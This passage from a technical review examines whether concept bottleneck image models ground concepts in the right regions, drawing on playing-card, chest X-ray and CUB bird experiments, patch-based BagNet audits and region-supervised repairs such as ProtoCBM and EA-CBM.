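
For models trained on random or poker cards, the share was between 70 and 80 per cent for most concepts. For a network of the same shape trained without concept labels, it was 30 to 40 per cent. With class-level poker cards, the share was low for most concepts and high only for the four of clubs, four of spades and five of clubs.

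These results depend on how LRP divides relevance. In *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby (2025) reports that applying a single rule throughout a network gave similar maps for different concepts. In a photograph of people canoeing near a suspension bridge, one such rule produced the same map for "canoe" and "suspension bridge". Using different rules at different depths produced a distinct map for each, and he used this combination for both the cards and the birds.

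Furby also tested the card models without saliency maps, by covering cards with a black mask. In models trained on random or poker cards, covering one card changed almost no score from present to absent except that card's own. When he covered the other two cards, the visible card's score usually stayed at present. The three cards act as controls for one another, so the mask itself can't easily explain the result.

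The 2021 bird study did not include a test on a model known to take each concept from the right place. LRP passed such a test here, so the whole-bird maps that the same LRP rules produced on CUB can't be blamed on a general inability to localise concepts. LRP might still have trouble with birds in particular.

### Two cards that always appear together

In class-level poker cards, the two and four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, so every picture has both or neither. Suppose that t is 1 when the two is visible and f is 1 when the four is visible. A detector for the two of hearts could compute

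s = a·t + (1 − a)·f,

with any value of a from 0 to 1:

| Detector for the two of hearts | Both visible | Neither visible | Only the two visible | Only the four visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the two (a = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the four (a = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses both (a = 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The training pictures cover only the first two columns after the detector's name. All three detectors are right on every training picture, so they have the same concept loss, and the labels give no reason to prefer the detector that uses the two card. More pictures of the same six hands would not help, but the second detector would make an error if even one picture had the four card without the two.

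If a is 0.5, a correct map divides the relevance equally between the two cards. For example, integrated gradients with a baseline of t = f = 0 would give each card a share of 0.5. Somebody who expected the map to mark only the two of hearts might wrongly blame the attribution method.

Furby and colleagues write that the two, three and four of hearts always appear together. But their list of hands also puts the three in the straight, and Furby's later account names only the two and the four. A detector for the two that relied on the three would therefore be wrong on every straight, unless it also used the other cards.

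The same argument applies to brown wings and brown heads that always occur together. A "brown wing" detector that uses only the head would fail on a species with brown wings and a black head. But with class-level labels, the network could still get that species right by recognising its bill and learning the exception.

### When the rest of the hand gives a card away

Furby and colleagues attribute the exceptions among the class-level cards to the variety of cards that appear with them. For instance, the four of clubs appears with two other fours in one hand and with the three of hearts and five of diamonds in another. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the five of diamonds appears in three hands with five different other cards, the most of any card, but its map failed. The five of clubs also had a high share, though it appears in only one hand.

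A better test is whether a card can be inferred from the other two in its hand. The pair and the high-card hand both contain the five of diamonds and ten of hearts, and differ only in whether the third card is the five of clubs or the four of spades. To score the five of clubs and the four of spades correctly, a model must therefore use the third card itself. Every other card in the table can be inferred from the rest of its hand. This explains two of the three high shares, but not the one for the four of clubs, which the model could have inferred from the other two cards.

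Furby and colleagues are sceptical of the high share for the five of clubs, because the maps for the five of diamonds and ten of hearts also marked that card. But any hand with the five of clubs is a pair that also contains the other two cards, so the model could use the five of clubs to predict all three concepts. All three maps could therefore be correct, even though only the five of clubs would be predicted from its own card.

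Furby's masking results mostly fit this explanation. For most class-level concepts, covering a card had little effect on that card's score, and the exceptions were the same three cards that had high shares. The two of hearts stayed "present" whichever card he covered, as expected if any two cards of the straight flush determine the third. Here the maps did not highlight the named card, and the masking results indicate that the model could often predict the concept without it.

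### Chest X-rays

The X-ray experiment used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest images. Furby and colleagues trained CBMs with 13 observations as concepts, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and support devices such as pacemakers. Software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and the team counted uncertain observations as present, so some labels are wrong.

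They compared the full, instance-level dataset with three class-level versions, built around the most common combinations of three, four and five concepts, respectively. In the three-concept version, lung opacity, pleural effusion (the fluid) and support devices always occurred together.

The class-level models produced similar maps for all the concepts present in an image. In one X-ray, the scores for five concepts were also nearly the same, between 0.941 and 0.945. A correct attribution method should produce similar maps in this case, because training on identical labels doesn't push the network to compute different scores for the concepts. The instance-level models produced clearly different maps for different concepts, so the X-ray results support the part of the argument about concepts that always occur together.

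The chest X-rays provide weaker evidence that varied labels lead a model to use the right part of an image. With Guided Grad-CAM, the average share of positive relevance inside radiologists' outlines was at most just under 40 per cent for the instance-level models and 20 to 30 per cent for the class-level ones. These shares are calculated over the whole image, so they are not comparable with the card results. The instance-level models did better on consolidation and atelectasis, two lung abnormalities, but worse on lung opacity. Furby and colleagues suggest that if a model uses the same area for every concept, the concept that belongs there will get a high share by chance.

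The two kinds of model differed in dataset size and accuracy as well as in how concepts occurred together. The class-level datasets were much smaller, at 44,974, 21,760 and 636 images, and average concept accuracy was 58 to 64 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the instance-level models. When Furby masked the outlined areas, most of the instance-level models' concept predictions did not change. Support devices were an exception, perhaps because a pacemaker has a distinct shape and little else in the image indicates one.

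A larger test also suggests that separate labels for each X-ray are not enough. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained ordinary classifiers on X-rays from another hospital and tested them on CheXpert. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5 per cent of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1 per cent with a vision transformer. Radiologists marking the same findings reached 88.8 per cent. The maps changed when Chapagai and colleagues randomised the networks' final layers, but this doesn't show whether the misses come from the classifier or from Grad-CAM.

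### Correlated concepts in CUB

Few concepts in CUB occur together as strictly as the two and four of hearts. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) calculated correlations between the labels, where 1 means that two concepts always occur together and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The strongest correlations were mostly between the same colour on neighbouring parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, or yellow underparts and a yellow belly.

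They then compared the model's accuracy on two groups of test photographs for each pair of concepts. In one group, both concepts were present or both were absent, and in the other, only one was present. A model that had learned the two concepts separately should be about equally accurate on both groups. For strongly correlated pairs, accuracy was lower when only one concept was present, which suggests that the model partly used one concept to predict the other.

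However, only 119 of the 5,095 pairs they tested had a correlation above 0.6, so correlated pairs alone probably don't explain why the maps for so many bird concepts covered the whole bird. Heidemann and colleagues acknowledge that models may also use more complex relations. For example, the model might infer concepts from the species.

They also removed the bill from one CUB photograph. The model still confidently predicted three concepts that describe the bill, and it still predicted two of them when they removed the whole head. This is only one bird, but the result agrees with the larger masking tests.

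For a more controlled test, the team generated pictures of two to four solid shapes and varied how often a torus, or ring, appeared with an icosphere, a ball made of flat triangles. They then tested the models on pictures in which the shapes were uncorrelated. The torus score stayed accurate at every correlation used in training, but the icosphere score became less accurate once the correlation reached about 0.9. If each shape appears in half of the pictures, a correlation of 0.9 means that only about 5 per cent of pictures contain exactly one of the two. With less training data, the drop began at lower correlations.

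When the torus and icosphere always appeared together, accuracy was 99.5 per cent for the torus and 43.1 per cent for the icosphere. The labels treated the two shapes alike, so the difference must come from how easily a network learns each one. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the torus is easier because its shape is distinctive. A bird model might likewise base a wing concept on the head if the head is easier to recognise, even though the training labels never favour it.

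Giving more weight to pictures with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy for the icosphere from 93.4 to 97.0 per cent at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent at 0.94. This can't work when the shapes always appear together, because then no picture has only one of them.

Correlation between concepts can be useful. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that correcting a concept score improved predictions more when concepts were more strongly correlated. But a wing colour score based on the bird's head is still not grounded in the wing.

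### From cards to photographs

The same problem occurs in ordinary photographs. Boats usually appear on water and trains on tracks, so a network that learns only from labels such as "boat" gets little information for separating the boat from the water. *Context Decoupling Augmentation for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) describes saliency maps that mark both. More pictures of boats on water don't resolve the ambiguity. According to *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation* (2019), adding training pictures improved precision for some objects, such as bottles, but hardly changed it for boats and trains.

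Variety can also help bird classifiers. When Koh and colleagues gave each CUB species its own type of background, their CBMs relied on the background less than ordinary networks did. They attribute this to several species sharing each concept, so the concept appears against several backgrounds.

But the cards are a much easier case than a bird's wing. They are separate, rigid objects with printed symbols, and a map only has to highlight one of three more than the others. A wing touches the back and belly, changes shape and may be the same colour as both. LRP could distinguish neighbouring cards reliably and still blur a wing into the rest of the bird.

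The card experiments also can't support everything that Furby and colleagues conclude from them. The researchers name accurate labels and varied combinations as two conditions for learning concepts from the right place. All three card datasets have accurate labels, so comparing them only tests variety. The test is also coarse, because the class-level version has six fixed hands and random cards allows 22,100. CUB falls in between, with 200 species and labels that are sometimes wrong. Switching to its noisier instance-level labels would change the variety and accuracy of the labels at once.

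## Bird concepts computed from small image patches

An attribution method drew the maps in the card and X-ray experiments, so those maps could still be wrong. In an October 2026 audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues avoided this problem for one kind of model by building a CBM that computes each concept score from a single small patch of the photograph, which anyone can look up.

### Tracing a score to one patch

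The model uses BagNet, a modified version of the widely used ResNet-50 that Brendel and Bethge introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). A 3 by 3 filter combines each position in a feature map with its neighbours, so every layer of such filters widens the area of the image that a feature depends on. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which ignore the neighbours. A feature in BagNet's last layer depends on a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues report in *This actually looks like that* (2024) that an ordinary ResNet-50 feature can depend on a square 427 pixels wide, which is wider than the usual 224-pixel image.

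A 33-pixel patch covers only about 2 per cent of such a picture, but it often contains enough to recognise an object. BagNet's top five predictions included the correct class for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet pictures when it used 33-pixel patches, and for 80.5 per cent when it used 17-pixel patches.

Saralajew and colleagues crop each photograph around the bird, resize it to 224 by 224 pixels and compute features for patches spaced 8 pixels apart. At each position (u, v), the network produces a vector ẑᵢ(u, v) for concept i and compares it with a learned vector p̂ᵢ that represents the concept. The concept score is the best match anywhere in the picture:

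sᵢ(x) = max over (u, v) of ẑᵢ(u, v) · p̂ᵢ

Both vectors have length 1, so the score lies between −1 and 1. The position of the best match in the grid also gives the position of the patch in the image. For example, a match in column 10 comes from a patch centred 16 + 8 × 10 = 96 pixels from the left edge.

Suppose the best match for "brown wing" is 0.8, from a patch on the head, and the best patch on the wing reaches only 0.6. The score is then 0.8, and no change outside the head patch can lower it. Repainting the wing could only raise the score, if a patch there came to exceed 0.8. This follows from the formula, without a gradient or a baseline. However, the formula doesn't show which pixels inside the patch mattered, or whether another patch matched almost as well. If the wing patch had reached 0.79, the peak would still be on the head, although the score could stay almost the same without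 the head.

Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to test attribution methods, since the correct answer is known. In the model above, the plain gradient of a concept score would be zero everywhere outside the winning patch. Integrated gradients could also mark other places, because a different patch may win in the images between the baseline and the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues did not run this comparison, which would have been a useful check on the 2021 bird maps.

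### How much the labels agree, and what they reveal

Saralajew and colleagues began their audit by comparing the class-level and instance-level labels for each photograph and each of the 112 concepts. The labels agreed for about 82 per cent of these photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were fully certain about raised agreement to just 84 per cent and discarded almost half of the pairs, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the mismatch.

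In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. In the rest, the worker did not record a concept that is typical of the species. Hidden parts, such as legs in grass, can therefore explain disagreements in at most about 6 per cent of all pairs.

Variation within a species can cause both kinds of disagreement. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the example of the black tern. Most of CUB's black terns have black underparts, but some have white ones, and the majority vote labels the underparts black for all of them. Models trained on these labels predicted black underparts even for the birds with white ones. When a model did recognise the white underparts, it could get the species wrong.

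Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score well above 82 per cent concept accuracy on class-level labels only if it predicts concepts that are not visible in the photograph. This goes a little too far, because some disagreements between workers' labels and class-level labels are the workers' mistakes. If a worker records the wrong colour for a plainly visible wing, a model that predicts the right colour will match the class-level label. In the audit, CBMs trained on instance-level labels matched 80 per cent of the instance-level labels in the test photographs but 84 per cent of the class-level ones, which suggests that this happens. The usual concept accuracies of around 95 per cent are still a reason for suspicion, but a model could exceed 82 per cent without predicting concepts that are not visible.

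The team also measured how well the concepts alone identify a species by giving three kinds of classifier the true instance-level labels without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, named the correct species for 37.5 per cent of the test birds, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. In the same audit, a joint CBM trained on class-level labels reached 72.6 per cent and a CEM 76.9 per cent.

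Those models must have used information that the yes-or-no labels do not contain. Some of it may be legitimate. For example, a photograph shows the exact shade of a brown wing, and a network may classify colours more consistently than different workers do. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37 per cent as the middle of a rough reference band rather than a limit.

### Shrinking the field of view

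To find out where the extra information comes from, the team trained versions of their model with different fields of view, all on class-level concept labels and without a species loss. They then froze each model and fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the model's concept scores, to predict the species. The probe receives only these scores, so its accuracy measures how much information about the species they contain.

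| Network | Width of the area each feature can use | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the concept scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Whole picture | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from beyond a local patch. The sweep supports this, but it does not show that the lost information came from the wrong parts of the bird. A striped wing or a long bill can easily be wider than 33 pixels, so a small patch also excludes some of the evidence a birder would use. The fall in concept accuracy suggests that this happened. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that swapping networks may change more than the field of view, and they do not present the sweep as an exact causal breakdown.

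They also point out that 43 per cent is close to the 37 per cent that the true labels allow. But the 43 per cent comes from a model trained on class-level labels, and the 37 per cent comes from instance-level labels. When the same patch model was trained on instance-level labels, the probe recovered only 25 per cent. Even an exact match would not show that the scores are grounded, because a score can come from the wrong part without any leakage.

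Adding a species loss to BagNet-33 raised the probe's accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent. Joint training can therefore make concept scores match their labels less well, even when the scores are computed from small patches.

The audit also offers a possible reason why saliency maps for different concepts often look alike. In a standard CBM, each concept score is the product of a shared feature vector g(x) and a weight vector wᵢ, which can be written as

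sᵢ(x) = ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖g(x)‖ · cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between them. In the CBM that the team examined, the two lengths accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the scores and the angle for 0.3 per cent. The length ‖g(x)‖ is the same for every concept, so anything in the photograph that increases it scales all the concept scores together. Correct maps for "brown wing" and "brown crown" could then look much the same. This CBM identified only 40 per cent of species correctly, though, so better models may behave differently. The patch model avoids the problem by fixing both lengths at 1.

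### Peaks that gather on the head

Saralajew and colleagues then checked whether the winning patch lay near the part that the concept describes. Their measure is the percentage of correct keypoints, or PCK:

PCK(α) = (1/N) Σ 1[d < α], where d = ‖centre of the winning patch − keypoint‖ / 224

They mainly report PCK@0.15, which counts a peak as correct if it lies within 0.15 × 224, or about 34 pixels, of the keypoint. (According to one note in the audit, they divide by the diagonal of the box around the bird, but the formula and the 34 pixels both use the image's width.) For paired parts such as wings, they measure to the nearer visible keypoint.

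The test includes a concept only if it is present, the worker was fairly sure about it, the model predicted it correctly and the part it describes is visible. That left about 68,000 photograph-concept pairs for the model trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for the one trained on instance-level labels. A circle of radius 34 pixels covers 7 per cent of the picture, so a peak placed at random would score about 0.07.

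| Part that the concept describes | PCK@0.15, class-level labels | PCK@0.15, instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model usually computed head concepts from patches on the head, but it seldom computed body or wing concepts from the right place. The patches that most strongly activated body and wing concepts were often on the head too. The 0.80 for head concepts is therefore weaker evidence that the model can tell parts apart, because a model that used head patches for every concept would also do well on head concepts.

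Instance-level labels produced a much more even result. The network, patches and list of concepts did not change, so the labels must be responsible for the difference. But part of the improvement may come from the peaks being more spread out. If a model ignored the concept and put its peak on the head in just over half of the photographs and on the body in the rest, it could score nearly as well on both head and body concepts.

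A stricter test separates these possibilities by comparing pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a brown wing and a brown crown. It counts how often the peak for one concept is closer to its own part than to the other's. If the peak did not depend on the concept, the score would be about 0.5. The model trained on class-level labels scored 0.519, and the one trained on instance-level labels scored 0.569. Some pairs involve neighbouring parts, which are hard to separate, and this lowers the scores. Even so, instance-level labels made the evidence only slightly more specific to the named part.

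With either kind of label, tail and leg concepts did only as well as random peaks or worse. Saralajew and colleagues suggest this is because the parts are small and lie at the edge of the bird, and because the grid is coarse. The grid can't explain much, since the permitted distance is about four grid steps. Part of the problem for tails is that each is marked by a single keypoint, so a patch further along a long tail counts as a miss. Legs may simply be hard to find. In *Fine-grained visual recognition with salient feature detection*, Feng, Wang and Ge (2018) trained a detector on the annotated positions of CUB's bird parts, and it located only 59 per cent of legs correctly, compared with 88 per cent of heads. They suspect that bird feet look too much like the branches and grass around them.

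### Why the head can stand in for the wing

When all images of a species share the same concept labels, a model can predict a concept from any patch that identifies the species, just as it can predict one card from another that always appears with it. The best patch for predicting "brown wing" may therefore be on whichever body part differs most between species.

On CUB, that part seems to be the head. Feng and colleagues trained a separate network on cut-out pictures of each part and tested how often it named the species:

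| Visible part | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole bird, cropped | 82.7 |
| Head | 77.0 |
| Wing | 53.2 |
| Breast | 48.6 |
| Leg | 31.7 |
| Tail | 29.5 |

The head alone was nearly as informative as the whole bird. An earlier study, *Part-Stacked CNN for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2015), used smaller parts and also found that a head part, the crown, was the most informative, at 57 per cent. But the beak was the least informative, at 10 per cent, so not every part of the head is highly informative. These networks received a whole part at once, whereas a 33-pixel patch may show only an eye and some of the feathers around it.

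Patch models can find the right evidence when the task requires it. Djoumessi and colleagues used BagNet-33 to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. Their model compares patches with examples from the training scans. In 40 test scans that an ophthalmologist had annotated, 87 per cent of the best-matching patches contained drusen. Hiding everything except the model's five best patches for each example left its performance almost unchanged. Drusen are small enough to fit into one patch. The label also depends on whether they are visible in the scan, whereas a bird species' label for wing colour is the same whether or not the wing is visible.

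### Blurring the named part

The position of a peak does not show how much the score would suffer without that patch. Saralajew and colleagues therefore adapted the removal tests of Huang and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues. They blurred the part that a concept describes and recorded how far the concept score fell. As controls, they blurred a random area or an unrelated part of the bird. They tested the patch model and a CEM, both trained on class-level labels. The control columns below follow from the differences that the audit reports:

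| Model | Range of the score | Drop, named part blurred | Drop, unrelated part blurred | Drop, random area blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch model | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 |
| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

It is safer to compare the figures within each row than between rows. The drops of 0.437 and 0.034 don't mean that the patch model is thirteen times as sensitive, because its scores are cosines and the CEM's are probabilities, which hardly move when they are close to 1 even if the evidence behind them weakens a lot. The two models also used different networks, crops and sets of photographs.

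In the patch model, blurring the named part lowered the score about one and a half times as much as blurring an unrelated part. In the CEM, blurring the named part lowered the score only about a tenth more, and both drops were tiny. The CEM result fits the earlier masking results on CUB, in which hiding the named part also made little extra difference.

Yet the same blurring changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4 per cent of cases. The prediction can change when the concept scores change little, because the CEM also passes a vector for each concept to the class predictor. The scores would therefore often not explain the new prediction. A probe that received only the CEM's scores named 69.7 per cent of species correctly, about 7 percentage points fewer than the CEM.

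The patch model's drop in score differed greatly between parts, which the average doesn't show. Blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.755 for head concepts but by only 0.135 for the other concepts. Saralajew and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model uses the head in place of other parts.

The blur may account for some of that difference. It destroys the shape of a bill or the pattern around an eye, but a blurred brown wing is still brown. Many CUB concepts are colours, so a model that did use the wing to detect its colour might lose little of its score when the wing is blurred. The audit's published figures also don't show how far wing scores fall when the head is blurred, which would be the most direct test. The evidence for the head as a stand-in therefore comes mainly from the positions of the peaks, which blurring does not affect.

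### What the patches add to the 2021 maps

Margeloiu and colleagues' maps could mean either that the models took wing and leg concepts from the wrong places or that the attribution methods produced misleading maps. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that the methods might be unsuitable. Misleading maps can't explain the patch model's results, because nobody has to estimate where its scores came from. That model still took most wing concepts from somewhere other than the wing, and it almost never took leg concepts from near the leg.

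Like the independent model of 2021, the patch model learned the same 112 concepts from class-level labels, without using a species loss to train the concept scores. The audit therefore shows that these labels can lead a model to use evidence from the wrong part of the bird even without joint training, and that faulty saliency maps are not needed to explain this error.

Before this result, faulty Grad-CAM++ maps alone might have explained Huang and colleagues' low localisation scores. We now know that at least one CBM has a real localisation problem, but not how much of the shortfall in the other models has the same cause.

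The audit can't show that an ordinary CBM relies on the head. The patch model bases each score on one patch, so even a slight advantage for the head puts the peak there. An ordinary CBM averages features from the whole picture, so it can combine a little evidence from each of the wing, head, belly and background, and it might use the wing more or less than the patch model does. The 2021 maps covered the whole bird without highlighting the head in particular. That would fit a model that combines evidence this way, but a faulty map could look the same.

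Saralajew and colleagues left the ordinary CBM and the CEM out of the keypoint test because neither has comparable maps of its own. They ran the blurring test on the CEM but not on the ordinary CBM. They also did not test whether correcting a concept score works less well when the score comes from the wrong part of the bird, such as the head instead of the wing.

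## Models trained to take each concept from its own region

The patch model shows that restricting what each feature can use isn't enough. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that small patches limit where the evidence can come from, but the labels determine which patches a model learns to use. A repair therefore has to add information about which evidence belongs to which concept. That information can come from the concepts' names, a second network, the usual positions of body parts, or annotated regions.

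### Repairs without annotated regions

Huang and colleagues introduced their part-based model, ProtoCBM, together with the concept trustworthiness score. They blame an averaging step for the poor localisation of ordinary CBMs, which average the features over the whole grid before computing any concept and so mix the head with the wing. ProtoCBM instead learns 2,000 prototypes and, like ProtoPNet, keeps only the best match for each. Each concept score is a weighted sum of these matches. The concept's map is the average of the similarity maps of its ten most heavily weighted prototypes. Three further losses are meant to keep the maps in the right place:

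- Cross-layer alignment compares the cells of the last grid with one another, and penalises the network if the pattern of similarities differs from that in an earlier layer, whose features are closer to the pixels.
- Cross-image alignment flips or rotates the photograph and penalises the network if its features don't move in the same way.
- Prediction alignment groups the concepts by body part. It pulls the centres of the maps together within a group and pushes different groups apart.

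On a ResNet-18, the standard CBM had a trustworthiness score of 22.6 per cent. The prototypes alone raised it to 44.6 per cent, and adding the three losses raised it to 62.8 per cent. On the four other convolutional networks, prediction alignment raised the score the most of the three losses, by 12 to 16 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues used no part locations in training, but the prediction alignment loss uses the grouping of concepts by part. This is weaker information than a location, because the loss depends only on the distances between maps. If all the wing concepts came from the head and all the head concepts from the wing, the loss would be the same. Only the concept labels can then push the model towards the right arrangement, and class-level labels do so weakly. The loss also acts directly on the maps later used to compute the trustworthiness score.

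Jeon and colleagues get their extra information from CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. Their locality-aware CBM needs no human concept labels. On CUB, its training works as follows:

1. The software cuts the photograph into 49 overlapping patches, each 56 pixels wide, and CLIP compares every patch with every concept phrase, such as "black beak".
2. For each patch, the model keeps the seven concepts that match best. It has one prototype per concept, and it learns which prototypes fit which patches through a side task of naming the species from a mixture of them.
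3. The three best-fitting concepts for each patch determine a target map for every concept.
4. A locality loss penalises differences between this target and the concept's Grad-CAM map before the ReLU.

Jeon and colleagues evaluated the model with Grad-CAM, the same kind of map that the loss had trained. The brightest region contained the annotated part for 72.4 per cent of concepts, compared with 65.3 per cent for the original label-free CBM. Part of this gain probably comes from larger bright regions. The share of the part's box that the bright region covered rose from 38 to 51 per cent, but the overlap as a share of the total area covered by the box and the bright region rose only from 28 to 30 per cent. If these averages described a single image, the bright region would have grown by about three quarters.

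In the deletion test, which doesn't depend on the maps, removing the part lowered this model's pre-sigmoid concept score by nearly 60 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for the original model. The locality loss therefore seems to have made the scores depend more on the part, although the test didn't compare this with the effect of removing a control box.

### A prior on where the parts lie

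Ramachandram's part-factorised model, from June 2026, uses a fixed table to assign each concept to one of 12 body parts. One query per part gathers features from a frozen vision transformer into a summary called a token. The score for "black wing" can use only the wing token. Size and shape concepts use a separate token for the whole bird.

The query for part p gives each patch n of the photograph an attention value, which a softmax then turns into a weight:

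S(p, n) = q_p · k_n / √d + log g_n − ‖φ_n − μ_p‖² / (2σ_p²)

The first term measures how well the patch's features k_n match the query q_p, where d is the length of both vectors. In the second term, g_n is the estimated probability that the patch lies on the bird. The third term is the prior, which lowers the weight of patches whose position φ_n is far from the part's expected position μ_p. The expected position starts at the part's average keypoint position and can change during training.

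Without a prior, the concept loss does not assign any particular query to the wing, so the attention maps collapse towards the centre of the bird. The prior separates the queries but does not place them correctly. With the prior alone, the attention peak was within one patch of the keypoint only 8.0 per cent of the time. A random point on the bird would succeed about 7 per cent of the time, because an average CUB bird covers about 127 of the 1,024 patches.

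A loss that pulls each query's centre of attention towards the keypoint produced most of the improvement, and it needed few annotations. Keypoints on about 27 photographs raised the figure to 52.8 per cent, and keypoints on all 5,394 raised it to 70.4. Species accuracy was 86.4 per cent without this loss, 88.5 with 27 photographs annotated and 88.9 with all 5,394 annotated.

The fixed table guarantees that a wing concept uses the wing token, but not that it uses the wing's pixels, because a transformer's features can contain information from other parts of the image. Ramachandram measures where the attention falls but does not test the effect of removing parts from the photographs.

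Correct attention also doesn't prevent leakage. Ramachandram trained one version in which the species loss updated the concept scores and one in which it did not. The first had about twice as much mutual information with the species per concept. Randomly corrupting half of its concepts barely changed its species accuracy, while the same corruption nearly destroyed the accuracy of the second. Yet the first version localised concepts better, at 70.8 per cent against 64.2.

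Hiding the pixels outside a region from the model can give a stricter guarantee that a concept comes from that region. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*. Their model, the PGCM, cuts the picture into parts and predicts concepts by matching each part, with everything else hidden, to learned example images. On CUB, however, they treated the whole photograph as one part, so the model could still use the head to predict a concept about the wing.

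### EA-CBM: one evidence map per concept

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, use annotated regions to train the concept scores themselves. Their evidence-aligned CBM, or EA-CBM, starts from the image half of CLIP, a vision transformer that represents a photograph as a grid of 256 cells with 1,024 features each. Training changes only the last block of this network. Each concept c has a filter w_c and a constant b_c, which turn the features F(p) of each cell p into an evidence map. The average of the map is the concept score:

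e_c(p) = w_c · F(p) + b_c

z_c = (1/256) Σ_p e_c(p)

The map therefore divides the score exactly among the cells, much like the map that Aysel and colleagues drew for post-hoc CBMs, but EA-CBM also trains the map. On CUB, Yan and colleagues draw a square around each keypoint, whose side ranges from 12 per cent of the bird's length for an eye to 32 per cent for a wing. They use the instance-level labels for all 312 attributes, of which 278 have a region.

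Three losses use these regions, in addition to the usual concept and species losses.

**Matching.** The model averages the features inside the region into a vector r and compares it with the filters of all labelled concepts:

L_match = −log [exp(cos(r, w_c)/τ) / Σ_d exp(cos(r, w_d)/τ)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between filters. The loss is small only if the features of a brown wing fit the "brown wing" filter better than any other, including "brown crown".

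**Grounding.** Matching does not stop the "brown wing" filter from also responding to the head. The second loss therefore penalises negative evidence inside the region and positive evidence outside it:

L_grnd = ½ [average inside of softplus(−ẽ/τ) + average outside of softplus(ẽ/τ)]

ẽ is the evidence map without its constant, and softplus(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of the ReLU. With Yan and colleagues' setting of τ = 0.2, a map with the value 0.4 everywhere has a loss of 1.13. If its values outside the region change to −0.4, the loss falls to 0.13. The inside and the outside count equally, so a tiny eye matters as much as the rest of the picture.

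**Matched perturbation.** The third loss changes the photograph. It covers the named region with a mixture of blurred image, average colours and noise, and records the change in the concept score, Δ_tar. It does the same for control regions on the same bird, which are other parts of similar size or shifted copies of the square, and records Δ_ctrl. With δ = 0.25, the loss for one control is

L_pert = softplus(δ + Δ_tar − Δ_ctrl) + ½ softplus(δ + Δ_tar) + ½ h(Δ_ctrl),

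where h grows with the size of the change in either direction. The score should fall when the named region disappears, fall by more than it does for a control, and stay about the same when only the control disappears. This builds the controlled removal test into training.

### Results with all the regions and with 5 per cent

On CUB, EA-CBM reached a trustworthiness score of 98.4 per cent. The best of twelve other CBMs, a sequential one, reached 56.2 per cent. The same network as EA-CBM but without the three region losses scored 17.8 per cent. This last comparison is more informative because the other models differ in design and most did not receive the regions. Species accuracy was almost the same, at 85.9 per cent with these losses and 86.2 per cent without them.

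The region losses did not make the concept predictions more accurate. Mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks photographs with a concept above those without it, was 32.0 per cent with them and 32.8 per cent without them. The noisy instance-level labels probably limit every model here.

The small drop in species accuracy may also depend on the network. When Yan and colleagues used CLIP's convolutional network instead, EA-CBM still had the highest trustworthiness score, at 76.2 per cent, but its species accuracy was only 54.3 per cent, compared with 60.3 for a sequential CBM and 68.9 for ProtoCBM. We can't tell whether the region losses caused this shortfall without results from the same network trained without them.

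Yan and colleagues also kept the annotations for only 5 per cent of the training photographs, or 200 photographs on CUB. The trustworthiness score was 81.7 per cent when those 200 had regions and all photographs had concept labels. It was 85.5 per cent when only those 200 had regions and concept labels, compared with 13.4 per cent for the same network without region losses.

Oddly, fewer labels gave a better score. The same happened on CUB with 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the annotations, although each figure comes from a single training run. This may be because a concept label without a region lets the model use evidence from anywhere on the bird. The labels still helped the model predict the concepts, since mean average precision fell to 23.0 per cent when only 200 photographs had them.

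Such a small number of regions may be enough because CLIP's features already distinguish the parts of a bird. Training on the regions would then only have to determine which of those features each filter uses. With CLIP completely frozen and all the regions available, the trustworthiness score was still 95.5 per cent. But species accuracy fell to 75.5 per cent, so training the last block matters for classification.

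### How much of the score is built in

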